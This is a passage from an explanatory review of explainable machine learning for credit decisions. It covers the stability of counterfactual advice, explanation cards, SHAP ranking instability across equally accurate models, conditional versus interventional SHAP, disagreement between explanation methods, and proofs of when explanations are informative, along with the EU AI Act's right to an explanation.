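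The bank would refuse the applicant today under all of these rules, and could truthfully give her the same advice. A bank would be unlikely to write such rules deliberately, but a model can learn them from a few unusual customers. In one of the paper's examples, a random forest of 20 trees predicted whether people in California had high incomes. In one counterfactual, working more hours gave a person a favourable prediction, but working even longer would have reversed it.

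To define the assumptions exactly, let f(x) be the score of application x, t the score needed for approval, x₀ the real application and x_C the counterfactual.

- **Monotonicity** in feature j means that increasing that feature further never loses the approval: f(x_C + a·eⱼ) ≥ t for every a ≥ 0, where eⱼ is a step of one unit in feature j alone. The full definition requires this for every input in a chosen set of approved inputs that includes x_C.
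- **Stability of the counterfactual** means that there are lower limits l and upper limits u, with l < x_C < u, such that f(x) ≥ t for every x between them.
- **Stability around the input** means that there are limits with l < x₀ < u such that f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (x_C − x₀)) for every x between them. In words, the model refuses everyone in this region now and would approve them all if they made the same change.

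Some limits can be infinite, which means that the feature can rise or fall as far as it likes.

With continuous features such as money, the closest possible counterfactual always fails both stability conditions. Suppose approval starts at exactly $14,000. Any range that extends even slightly below $14,000 includes refusals, and someone who starts with $3,999 and saves $10,000 ends up a dollar short. The same happens with any model, because every point on the straight line between the application and the closest counterfactual is closer to the application, so the model must refuse it. Advice that still works after small changes therefore has to overshoot the threshold, for instance by recommending $15,000, which makes it harder to follow.

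Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability fails their 2025 test of informativeness. But passing the test is not enough for an applicant, because a region of any size meets the conditions, even a range of $13,999 to $14,001.

### An explanation card for a loan

Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards that state how far the advice can be trusted, for counterfactuals as well as SHAP values. Their example uses a decision tree trained on the South German Credit data, a set of past loans with amounts in Deutschmarks (DM).

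The card opens with the decision and the counterfactual: the system refused the loan because the applicant had no savings, and the advice is to open a savings account and put 100 DM in it. "Because" is a little too strong, since another change might also have led to approval.

The card's next lines describe the region around the counterfactual. The advice holds as long as the applicant has savings above 100 DM and does not open a checking account, regardless of housing and other loans. Saving more than the advised amount is therefore safe. The checking account condition is the most valuable part of the card, because the counterfactual alone does not reveal it and an applicant might well open a checking account on the same visit to the bank.

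Changes in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of financial dependents, may alter the decision.

The final lines describe when similar applicants get the same result. Applicants who are younger than 26.5, have no checking account and have savings below 100 DM receive the same refusal and the same advice. A 26-year-old cannot tell from this whether the advice stops working at 27 or the model treats older applicants differently to begin with. Stating the ages at which the advice works would be more useful to someone who needs time to save.

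### How to compute the region

A decision tree puts each application through a series of tests, such as "Is the balance above $13,500?", until it reaches an endpoint called a leaf. Every application that reaches the same leaf gets the same decision. To find the region of stability, the provider follows the counterfactual down the tree and lists the tests on its path.

Suppose the 32-year-old's counterfactual passes three tests: a balance above $13,500, an age of 35 or under, and an income above $42,000. The tree approves every application that passes them, so her plan to reapply at 34 with an income of $55,000 would work. The advised balance of $14,000 is $500 above the threshold, which leaves her some room for error. Features that the path does not test, such as housing, can change without affecting the decision.

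Finding the region around the input takes one more step. Suppose the leaf that led to her refusal covers balances up to $13,500, ages up to 40 and incomes above $45,000. The provider takes the approving region and lowers its balance limit by the recommended $10,000, to $3,500. The region around the input is where this shifted region overlaps the leaf, which covers balances between $3,500 and $13,500, ages up to 35 and incomes above $45,000. The tree refuses everyone in it now and would approve them all after they saved another $10,000. Someone with $2,000 is outside it because the same saving would take them only to $12,000.

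For a single tree, this takes almost no computation, and software can insert the results into a standard text. Forests are harder because each decision combines many trees, whose leaves overlap in complicated ways. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) review several methods for finding regions. One exact method is impractical for forests of a reasonable size, and neither its faster version nor two other methods guarantee that the model approves every point in the region. The researchers use FACET, a recent method for forests that they say is efficient and provides this guarantee. The guarantee matters more than the size of the region because an applicant may spend years meeting the stated conditions.

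A correct region can still be unhelpful. It may be too small for anyone to stay inside while carrying out the advice, though the card would at least show this. It may also leave out other approved cases, because a leaf usually covers only part of the area in which a tree approves loans. In another example card from Günther and colleagues, a model predicts a low income for someone with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week. The advice is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours, which is guaranteed to change the prediction as long as the person's education does not go beyond a master's. The model might also predict a high income for someone with a doctorate, but the card does not show whether it does.

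The region also describes only the current model, so the bank can invalidate the advice by retraining. A card is more useful if it states how long the bank will honour the advice.

### What readers infer, and whether ranges help

VanNostrand and colleagues tested how well 252 adults in the United States understood explanations of refused loan applications. One group saw single-value counterfactuals, such as an income of $854, and the other saw ranges, such as $412 to $1,013, within which the model was guaranteed to approve the loan. Each person answered 12 questions about which change would most likely lead to approval, whether a new application would succeed, and which feature of an approved application would most easily cause a refusal if it changed slightly.

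The average score was 9.24 with ranges and 5.46 with single values. Judging by the number of answer options, random guessing would probably have scored between 4 and 5. Scores did not differ significantly between explanations shown as a table, a sentence or a chart.

Of the 125 participants who saw single values, 45 said they had answered by looking for applications "close" or "similar" to the counterfactual. This approach is natural, but similarity to the counterfactual is an unreliable guide to the outcome. In the example above, an application that is one dollar short is very close to the counterfactual but still fails, while one with twice the savings is far from it and may succeed.

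The group with single values could not have worked out some of the answers, because single values do not show how near each feature is to the model's boundary. Their low scores are therefore better evidence of missing information than of careless reading. The group with ranges could often answer just by checking whether a number fell within the range on the screen. The experiment shows that people can use ranges correctly, which is what an applicant needs, but it is weaker evidence that they understood the model.

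*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested that directly by asking 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of a random forest. Participants saw no explanation, SHAP values, a single counterfactual, or a counterfactual with intervals that each covered a tenth of the feature's full range. The counterfactuals described how the house would have to differ for the model to predict a price 50,000 lower.

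In the first 20 trials, participants saw the model's prediction and, in some groups, an explanation. Only the group with intervals estimated the true price significantly better than the group without explanations. In the next 20 trials, participants guessed the model's prediction for a new house before seeing it. No type of explanation made them significantly better at this, even though they had studied 20 predictions and received feedback after each guess.

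In the final trials, participants could estimate the price themselves or let the model do it. The interval group relied on the model more often than the group without explanations, although this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Greater reliance was probably sensible here, because people tended to make larger errors on their own. But the experiment used only one model, so it cannot show whether intervals would also lead people to trust a bad one.

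Röber and colleagues have limited evidence for their claim that interval explanations are clearly superior. Intervals did better than no explanation, but the differences between intervals, single counterfactuals and SHAP values were not statistically significant. Ranges had a much larger advantage in the loan experiment, probably because its questions were about the same kind of local change that the ranges described. Neither experiment followed real applicants who acted on the advice, and Günther and colleagues have not yet tested their cards on users.

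### The legal right to an explanation

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision about them and of the main elements of that decision. It covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, must provide the explanation, not the company that built it.

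The start date of this right is not entirely clear. Most of the Act applies from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but it did not amend Article 86. According to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, obligations the amendment does not address keep their original dates. On that basis, the right has existed since August 2026.

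Article 86 may not help many refused applicants yet. The postponed parts include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Article 111 exempts organisations that use high-risk systems placed on the market before the postponed date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would exempt every credit-scoring system in use today, except that systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. The amendment does not specify how Article 86 should work in the meantime, so the courts may have to decide.

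Applicants whose refusal was fully automated may have a better claim under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. Günther and colleagues, citing a 2025 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice, now read it as requiring some form of explanation for such decisions. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation.

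A bare counterfactual would probably not satisfy Article 86. "You would have received the loan with a balance of $14,000" omits the system's role, such as whether a loan officer reviewed the score or could have overruled it. A counterfactual may also leave out a main element of the decision, as the white students' counterfactuals left out race. Günther and colleagues suggest that a bank could use an explanation card as one input when writing its explanation. The card would give the applicant a better account of what the model requires, but the bank would still have to explain how it used the model's score.

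## Correlated features: different explanations from equally accurate models

A bank that retrains its lending model may make the same decisions as before but give different reasons for them. This happens most easily when two features carry nearly the same information, because the model can rely on either one.

Suppose a bank records each applicant's income twice, once from the applicant and once from the employer, and the two figures, x₁ and x₂, always match. Both are scaled so that 0 is a low income and 1 a high one. The models x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 give the same output for every real applicant, so no test on the bank's data can distinguish them. But for an applicant at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, SHAP gives attributions of (1, 0) for the first model, (0, 1) for the second and (0.5, 0.5) for the third.

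Each explanation correctly describes its own model. The models differ only on inputs missing from the data, such as (1, 0), where they output 1, 0 and 0.5. Such an input could occur if an applicant's employer sent an outdated figure.

Researchers call a set of models with nearly equal accuracy on the same data a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Random choices during training, such as which cases each decision tree is trained on, help determine which of these models the bank uses.

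### Faithful, stable and complete rankings

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can have three desirable properties at once. They write φⱼ(f) for the importance of feature j in model f, for instance its average absolute SHAP value, and define the properties as follows:

- A ranking is faithful to f if it puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
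- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness property of SHAP.)

The proof requires two models that rank features j and k in opposite orders, as happens with x₁ and x₂ in the income example. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, it also puts j above k for the model in which k is more important, so it is unfaithful to that model.

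The proof is short because stability is a strong requirement, since a ranking that is the same for every model cannot reflect differences between them. It is harder to establish how often trained models rank the features differently, and for this Caraker and colleagues rely on symmetry. If two features have the same relationship with the outcome, swapping their roles in a model gives an equally accurate model with the two attributions exchanged. A training method that treats both features alike is equally likely to produce either order, so two separately trained models will rank them differently half the time.

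If one feature matters slightly more, the share of models that contradict the usual order is roughly

flip rate ≈ Φ(−Δ/σ)

Here Δ is the average gap between the two attributions, σ is the standard deviation of that gap from one trained model to the next, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The flip rate is 16% when Δ equals σ and 2% when Δ is twice σ. Caraker and colleagues checked the formula on 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. It worked well when Δ/σ was above 0.5, but below that it predicted a flip rate of 40% when the actual rate was 18%.

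They also formalised their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The formalisation contains 305 theorems and 16 axioms. The impossibility theorem uses none of the axioms and assumes only that models with opposite rankings exist. The numerical results for boosted trees need axioms, including the assumption that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it. Lean confirms that the results follow from these axioms, but only experiments can show how well real trees satisfy them. In 50 trained models, the ratio of importance to splits typically varied between features by about 35% for the simplest trees and 66% for deeper ones.

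### Why boosted trees favour one feature

Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes how this concentrates credit on one of several correlated features. Once an early tree has used a feature, the remaining errors contain less of the information that the feature shares with the others, so later trees are less likely to use the others. Restricting each tree to a random selection of features weakens this effect but does not remove it.

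Caraker and colleagues estimate its size for normally distributed features with correlation ρ. Knowing the first feature accounts for a share ρ² of the variance of the second, which leaves 1 − ρ². With T trees, their axioms give T/(2 − ρ²) splits to the first feature and (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²) to the second, so

φ(first)/φ(second) = 1/(1 − ρ²)

At a correlation of 0.9, this ratio is 1/0.19, or about 5.3. With 100 trees, the first feature would get 84 splits and the second 16, even if both were equally useful.

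The effect was much smaller in simulations at the same correlation, where the ratio of splits was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. One reason is that a tree with a single split divides cases into just two groups, which captures at most 2/π, or 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. Allowing for this lowers the predicted ratio to about 2.1, close to the 2.0 measured for such trees. The theory can also underestimate the effect. At a correlation of 0.3, it predicts a ratio of 1.1, but trees ten levels deep had a ratio of 2.2.

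The ratio also depends on the type of model. The lasso tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest, so the ratio can be infinite. In a random forest, the trees do not depend on one another's errors, and the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

### What changes after retraining

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted models on a breast tumour dataset with 30 features. Two features, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", measure the largest cell nuclei in a sample and have a correlation of 0.98. Their order in the importance ranking flipped 48% of the time. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but differed in importance, and its order flipped only 2% of the time, so correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable.

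Some of the instability came from the experiment, because each model had a different split between training and test data. Using the same split for every model reduced the number of feature pairs with a flip rate above 10% from 162 to 102, out of 435. Turning off random sampling during training gave 50 identical models, but a bank that did this would still get a different model when its data changed. When the researchers trained models without random sampling on different 80% subsets of the data, 45 pairs were unstable.

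Neural networks were less stable than boosted trees on these data, with 87% of pairs above the 10% threshold. SHAP's own sampling explained little of this instability, since only 11% of pairs were unstable when the researchers kept one network fixed and repeated the explanation with new comparison data.

They also surveyed 77 public datasets and trained 20 models on each. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features had a flip rate above 10%. Datasets with more features had more chances to contain such a pair. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 to 99.

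These experiments mostly concern global rankings, which average over many cases. Unstable global rankings do not always imply unstable explanations of single cases, although Caraker and colleagues argue that single-case explanations must be at least as unstable on average. Suppose income clearly matters more for half of all applicants and debts for the other half. The two averages could be nearly equal and their order could change with every retraining, while each applicant's explanation still ranked the two features in the same order. The impossibility proof does apply to a single case whenever two models rank its features in opposite orders, as they do for the applicant at (1, 1).

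Lenders in the United States must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The most direct evidence about individuals comes from Caraker and colleagues, who simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and three unrelated features. They trained 25 models and used each one to find the main reason for refusal for each of the 6,602 refused applicants. For 43% of these applicants, the main reason depended on which model the lender used.

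The problem may be smaller for real lenders. In another simulation in the paper, one feature was clearly more important, so no reasons changed at correlations between 0.5 and 0.7, although 28% changed at 0.9. In the paper's analysis of real data from Lending Club, no pairs were unstable. The applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed three times as much to the predictions.

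### Averaging over many models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is DASH, short for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP. It trains many models, averages their attributions and reports a tie when the average gap between two features is too small to distinguish from chance. Averaging M independent models divides the variance of the gap by M. To keep the flip rate at 5% or below, the number of models must satisfy

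M ≥ 2.71 · σ²/Δ²

In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced flips from 18.7% to 3.7%, but for perimeter and area in the tumour data, it reduced them only from 44.8% to 29.8%. The formula suggests this pair needs about 120 models. The paper reports no flips after averaging 50 models, but the researchers had trained only 50, so they probably had no second average to compare with the first.

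DASH gives up completeness, since it reports ties. Reporting a tie can be more honest than ranking the features. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that income and debt-to-income ratio were jointly the main factors. The more serious loss is that the explanation no longer describes the model that made the decision. Suppose the bank uses the model x₁, but training produces the model x₂ just as often. The average attribution is (0.5, 0.5), although correcting the employer's figure, x₂, would not help the applicant. Caraker and colleagues accept that someone debugging a particular model needs that model's own SHAP values, and recommend adding a warning that these values are unstable.

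Reporting one total for a correlated group takes less work. In the income example, the two attributions add up to 1 for all three models, because their outputs match at both the input and the baseline. The applicant cannot learn from a total which figure to correct, but retraining is less likely to change the total.

### True to the model or true to the data

DASH changes which models the explanation covers. Another approach keeps a single model and changes how SHAP handles missing features. The usual version, known as interventional SHAP, ignores any correlation between the known features and the values it fills in for the others. Conditional SHAP takes that correlation into account:

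v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Suppose half of all applicants are at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1), so every model's average output is 0.5. The table shows the attributions for an applicant at (1, 1).

| Model | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| x₂ | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

Conditional SHAP gives the same explanation for all three models, because knowing either income figure reveals the other. But it therefore credits x₂ even in a model that never uses it. Interventional SHAP avoids this mistake by running the model on inputs such as (1, 0), which no applicant has and for which the model's behaviour may be arbitrary.

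*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) argues that the right version depends on the question. According to the paper, a refused applicant needs an explanation that is true to the bank's model, while a biologist looking for the genes behind a disease needs one that is true to the data. The paper tests both cases.

To test explanations for loan applicants, they trained a logistic regression on Lending Club data to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then replaced each feature with its average, one at a time from the top. The predicted risk fell much faster with interventional rankings. This result is close to guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional SHAP value is exactly how much the output falls when the feature's average replaces its real value. They also measured only the model's prediction, and changing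 a feature might not make the applicant more likely to repay.

One experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The response was first predicted with a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP because it shared credit with correlated genes that the model had left out. Switching to the elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features, made interventional SHAP better at finding the right genes too. Someone who wants to learn about the data, such as a biologist, may therefore do better to change the model than the explanation method.

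Chen and colleagues point out that by crediting unused features, conditional SHAP can reveal when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its designers removed. But the attributions depend on which unused features the analyst includes. In one example, a linear model predicted mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model did not use body mass index, but when the researchers added it to the explanation, it received some of the credit and the other features received less.

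Conditional SHAP is also harder to compute. It requires an estimate of how every set of features predicts the others, and the number of sets doubles with each new feature. For linear models with normally distributed features, Chen and colleagues found a way to do the slow part of the computation once and reuse the result for every applicant.

Nor does conditional SHAP always stop rankings from changing. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. For the model x₁ at (1, 1), knowing x₁ gives an expected output of 1, and knowing only x₂ gives 0.9. The conditional attributions are therefore

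φ₁ = ½ · 1 + ½ · (1 − 0.9) = 0.55 and φ₂ = ½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0 = 0.45

For the model x₂ they are reversed, so the order still flips even though the gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.1. Caraker and colleagues prove that the impossibility extends to conditional SHAP when two features have equal effects and symmetrical causal roles. Their experiments are weaker evidence for this, because the software they used only approximates conditional SHAP.

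In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B on text in which a marker replaced randomly chosen words or parts of words. Using the same marker to remove words for an explanation therefore gives the model a familiar kind of input, which makes its response to missing words less arbitrary. However, another training run could still produce a model that relies on different words.

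### Disagreement between explanation methods

Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same model. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared six methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, on two kinds of neural network for language tasks, and found that in most cases none of them agreed.

A year later, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Nearly all said the attribution values could not be compared between methods.

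Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

If two lists of five features share three, their feature agreement is 0.6. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, sign agreement only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement only those that match in both ways. The other two measures compare how two explanations order a set of features that the user selects. One uses a rank correlation, and the other uses the share of feature pairs in the same order.

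The researchers then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. One interviewee described two explanations of a refused loan. Bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in the first and against it in the second. The interviewee would trust the prediction given the first explanation but not the second, a judgement based on plausibility rather than faithfulness.

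Faithfulness scores may not settle which explanation to choose, because *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reports that the scores also disagree on tabular data. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models to make explanation methods agree more. This could help if it produces simpler models, since many methods give matching answers for a linear model with a shared baseline. But agreement between methods would still not show which of several equally accurate models the bank had trained. For the model x₁, every method might correctly give x₂ no credit, but retraining could reverse that result.

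### An index of reliability

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI), which measures how much an explanation changes under ordinary disturbances:

ERI = 1/(1 + drift)

Drift is the average distance between the attributions before and after the disturbance. An explanation that does not change scores 1, and one with a drift of 1 scores 0.5. Separate versions of the index cover small random noise in the input, redundant features, changes to the model during training or retraining, shifts in the data, and steps from one moment to the next in a sequence.

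The redundancy test adds a near-copy of an existing feature and compares the explanation with one computed after merging the two. Before the comparison, it deletes the copy's attribution instead of adding it to the original's, which penalises explanations that split credit between the two features. For the model (x₁ + x₂)/2, each income figure has an attribution of 0.5, so deleting one leaves 0.5, while the merged feature would get 1.

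Sengupta and colleagues tested methods on brain recordings, human activity data and Norwegian electricity demand. No common method was reliably stable. Between training checkpoints, for example, integrated gradients drifted less than SHAP on the brain recordings (0.68 compared with 0.84) but more on electricity demand (0.93 compared with 0.56). Some of the published figures need caution, because one SHAP drift is −0.29, which is impossible for a distance, and MCIR, the method with the best results, has zero drift by construction.

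A high score does not mean that an explanation is informative. On the brain recordings, random attributions scored 0.996 for stability over time, higher than SHAP (0.988) and integrated gradients (0.977). In another test, a constant explanation scored 1, but the features it selected were useless for prediction. Gradient × input scored only 0.21, yet a simple model using the features it ranked highest accounted for 87% of the variation in the outcome.

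Sengupta and colleagues call stability necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. The result for gradient × input is hard to reconcile with this claim. The claim also fails when retraining replaces the model x₁ with x₂, because a faithful explanation must then move all the credit from one income figure to the other. An engineer could test whether such a change is justified by running both models on (1, 0). It is justified if the output falls from 1 to 0 from the old model to the new one.

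## When one explanation reveals anything about a model's other predictions

An engineer can run a lending model on any input, but a refused applicant usually has only the decision and the explanation. For people in the applicant's position, Günther and colleagues designed a test of whether an explanation is informative, meaning that it reveals something about the model's other predictions. In a paper first posted in 2025 and revised in November 2026, they prove that gradients, SHAP values, most anchors and most counterfactuals fail this test if the model could be arbitrarily complex.

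### The models that remain possible

Let f be the bank's model, x₀ the applicant, and F the class of models that the applicant considers possible, such as all decision trees. The test compares two groups within F:

F_predict = every g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = every g in F_predict for which the explanation at x₀ would also be correct

The applicant knows after the decision that the bank's model is in F_predict, and after the explanation that it is in F_explain.

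An explanation is non-trivial if F_explain is smaller than F_predict, so that it excludes at least one model. This condition is very easy to meet. For example, a decision tree's gradient is zero except at its cut-offs. Learning that the gradient is zero at an income of $50,000 excludes any tree with a cut-off at exactly $50,000. But a tree with a cut-off one cent higher is still possible, and it makes the same predictions as the excluded tree for almost everyone.

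The definition of an informative explanation therefore looks at predictions. Draw a random sample S of n people and list the outputs that a model gives them. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample, there is some chance that a list of outputs was possible before the explanation and is impossible after it:

P(F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S) > 0

The symbol ⊊ means that the second set contains every list in the first, plus at least one other. The gradient of a tree fails this test because the cut-off can always move into the gap between $50,000 and the nearest income in the sample. An explanation that only repeats the prediction also fails, although it is perfectly faithful.

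The result depends on what the applicant already knows. If a bank had published the weights of its linear model, the applicant would learn nothing new from the gradient.

### A slope and a small wiggle

Consider two models of one feature between 0 and 1:

f(x) = x and g(x) = x − 0.001·sin(3000(x − 0.5))

Suppose f(x) = x and g(x) = x − 0.001·sin(3000(x − 0.5)). The two functions never differ by more than 0.001, and both output 0.5 at x = 0.5. But the slope of g is 1 − 3·cos(3000(x − 0.5)), which is −2 at x = 0.5, while the slope of f is 1.

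If the applicant knows that the model is a straight line, f is the only line with an output of 0.5 at their input and a slope of 1. Before the explanation, the model could have been any line through that point, including 1 − x. The gradient is informative because, together with that point, it determines the output for every other input.

Now suppose the model can be any smooth curve within 0.001 of some straight line. The sine wave shows how little a slope may mean, but it slightly changes most outputs, and the definition requires exact matches. Günther and colleagues therefore confine the change to a gap in the sample. The sample almost certainly contains no input at exactly 0.5, so there is a gap around that point. If the original model is the falling line 1 − x, a short piece of f, which rises, can replace it inside the gap and rejoin it smoothly before the nearest sampled input. If the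 rising piece extends 0.0002 to each side, it departs from 1 − x by at most 0.0004, so the new model still belongs to the class.

This model has the same prediction and gradient as f at 0.5, but its output at every sampled input x is 1 − x. The same construction works for any other starting model and any sample, so the gradient does not rule out any list of outputs for the sampled inputs. Someone who sees a slope of +1 cannot be certain whether the output generally rises or falls.

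Gradients become informative again if there is a limit on how fast the slope can change. If it changes by at most β per unit of x, a step of length h changes the output by

f′(x₀)·h, give or take βh²/2

With a slope of 1 and β = 2, a step of 0.1 raises the output by between 0.09 and 0.11. But the slope of g can change at a rate of 9,000, so for the same step the formula gives a change of 0.1 plus or minus 45. It guarantees a rise only for steps shorter than about 0.0002. The gradient still counts as informative, because a sampled input could fall within that distance of 0.5.

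### Results for four kinds of explanation

The table lists the main results, which assume continuous features and data that can fall anywhere in the input space.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on the slope; all polynomials | Functions with limits on the slope and on how fast it changes; polynomials of limited degree with limited coefficients |
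| SHAP (interventional) | Trees of any depth; additive models built from such trees | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with a limited slope, if the score of the counterfactual is also given |
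| Closest possible counterfactual | | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions |

When the slope of a model's score is limited, a counterfactual with a known score also reveals predictions for nearby inputs, because the score's distance from the cut-off determines how far the input can move before the decision could change. If the score at the advised balance is 0.2 above the cut-off and a $1,000 change in balance moves it by at most 0.1, every balance within $2,000 of the advised one also leads to approval.

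The closest possible counterfactual does reveal something about the model's other predictions. If no nearer application would succeed, the model must refuse everyone who is nearer to the applicant than the counterfactual is. This tells the applicant only about refusals, so they still cannot tell whether saving more than the advised amount would work. Most software does not guarantee that it has found the closest counterfactual. A guarantee that covers only changes to one feature at a time is not enough, because almost no one in a random sample would differ from the applicant in just one continuous feature.

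### Why the depth of a tree matters

SHAP can reveal something about a shallow tree. Suppose the tree uses one feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and outputs 0 at x₀ = 0.4 with a SHAP value of −0.25. By completeness, the tree's average output is 0.25.

If the tree has a single cut-off, and so only two outputs, the SHAP value rules out an output of 1 at x = 0.5. The cut-off would have to lie between 0.4 and 0.5, so the tree would output 1 for at least half of all inputs. Its average output would then be at least 0.5, which is too high to match the SHAP value. A tree with two cut-offs can output 1 at x = 0.5 and still match the SHAP value. For example, it can output 0 below 0.49, 1 between 0.49 and 0.51, and about 0.47 above 0.51, which gives an average of 0.25.

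The general proof uses the same idea. A tree with K levels has at most 2^K leaves. If a sample is so varied that a tree needs all its leaves to fit it, none are left to correct the average, and the SHAP values can exclude some lists of outputs.

With several features, the SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with x₀. A random sample of continuous features almost never includes such inputs. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore give each sampled person a separate tiny leaf with any output, and keep the average the same by adjusting outputs elsewhere. If outputs lie between −1 and 1 and ten of these leaves each cover 0.01% of the population, they shift the average by at most 0.002. Changing the output by 0.02 for another 10% of the population would offset that shift.

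Günther and colleagues also give a case in which limiting complexity does not help. When two features always match, like the two income figures discussed earlier, changing a model's outputs for mismatched inputs, which never occur, can give it almost any interventional SHAP values. They prove that SHAP is uninformative in this case even for a simple class of models that are constant on each cell of a fixed grid and have an average output of zero.

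### Anchors and their exceptions

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, measure an anchor, a rule A that almost always fixes the prediction, in two ways:

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x₀), given that z satisfies A)

coverage(A) = P(z satisfies A)

Here z is a randomly altered copy of the input. Precision is the share of copies matching the rule that get the same prediction as the input, and coverage is the share of all copies that match the rule. The algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most promising candidates at each step. It uses most of its model queries on candidates whose precision is hard to tell apart. It returns the rule with the greatest coverage among those that have, with high confidence, a precision of at least 95%.

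For one model of loans on Lending Club, a credit score of 649 or below was enough for a prediction of "bad loan". A score between 649 and 699 and a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000 were together enough for "good loan". Anchors can have many more conditions near a decision boundary. When a census model gave one man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, his anchor had nine conditions, so it applied to hardly anyone else.

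Because an anchor includes its own conditions, people can see when it applies. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course to predict a model's output on new cases, or to answer "I don't know". After seeing one anchor for the census model, they attempted 43% of cases and got all of those right. With one LIME explanation, they attempted 89% and got 68% of those right. But after two explanations for the census model, they were right on 87% of the cases they attempted with anchors and 90% with LIME.

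These results are consistent with the theorem that an anchor with exceptions is uninformative for trees of any depth. The theorem means that, for any finite sample, every list of decisions remains possible. If the precision is 95%, the model can contradict the rule for 5% of the people who match it. A deep tree can put each sampled person in a tiny leaf, assign them any decision, and keep the total share of exceptions at exactly 5%. But someone who expects the stated decision for a randomly chosen person who matches the rule will still be right 95% of the time, which is why the students did well.

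If an anchor has a precision of exactly 1, which Günther and colleagues call perfect, everyone who matches its rule gets the same decision, apart from cases with zero probability. A random sample has some chance of including people who match, and the anchor then rules out any list of decisions for the sample that gives one of them the opposite decision. This holds however complex the tree is.

Perfect anchors may be rare. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, translated boosted trees into logical formulas and used a solver to search for inputs that satisfied an anchor but got a different prediction. In a small example about animals, the anchor for a pit viper was "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins", which was supposed to guarantee the prediction "reptile". A toad also fit this description, but the model classified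 it as an amphibian.

The solver can also repair a rule by starting with all the input's features and dropping those not needed to guarantee the prediction. The table compares the original anchors with the repaired rules.

| Data | Features | Anchors with a counterexample | Average conditions, original | Average conditions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 12 | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
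| Lending Club | 9 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
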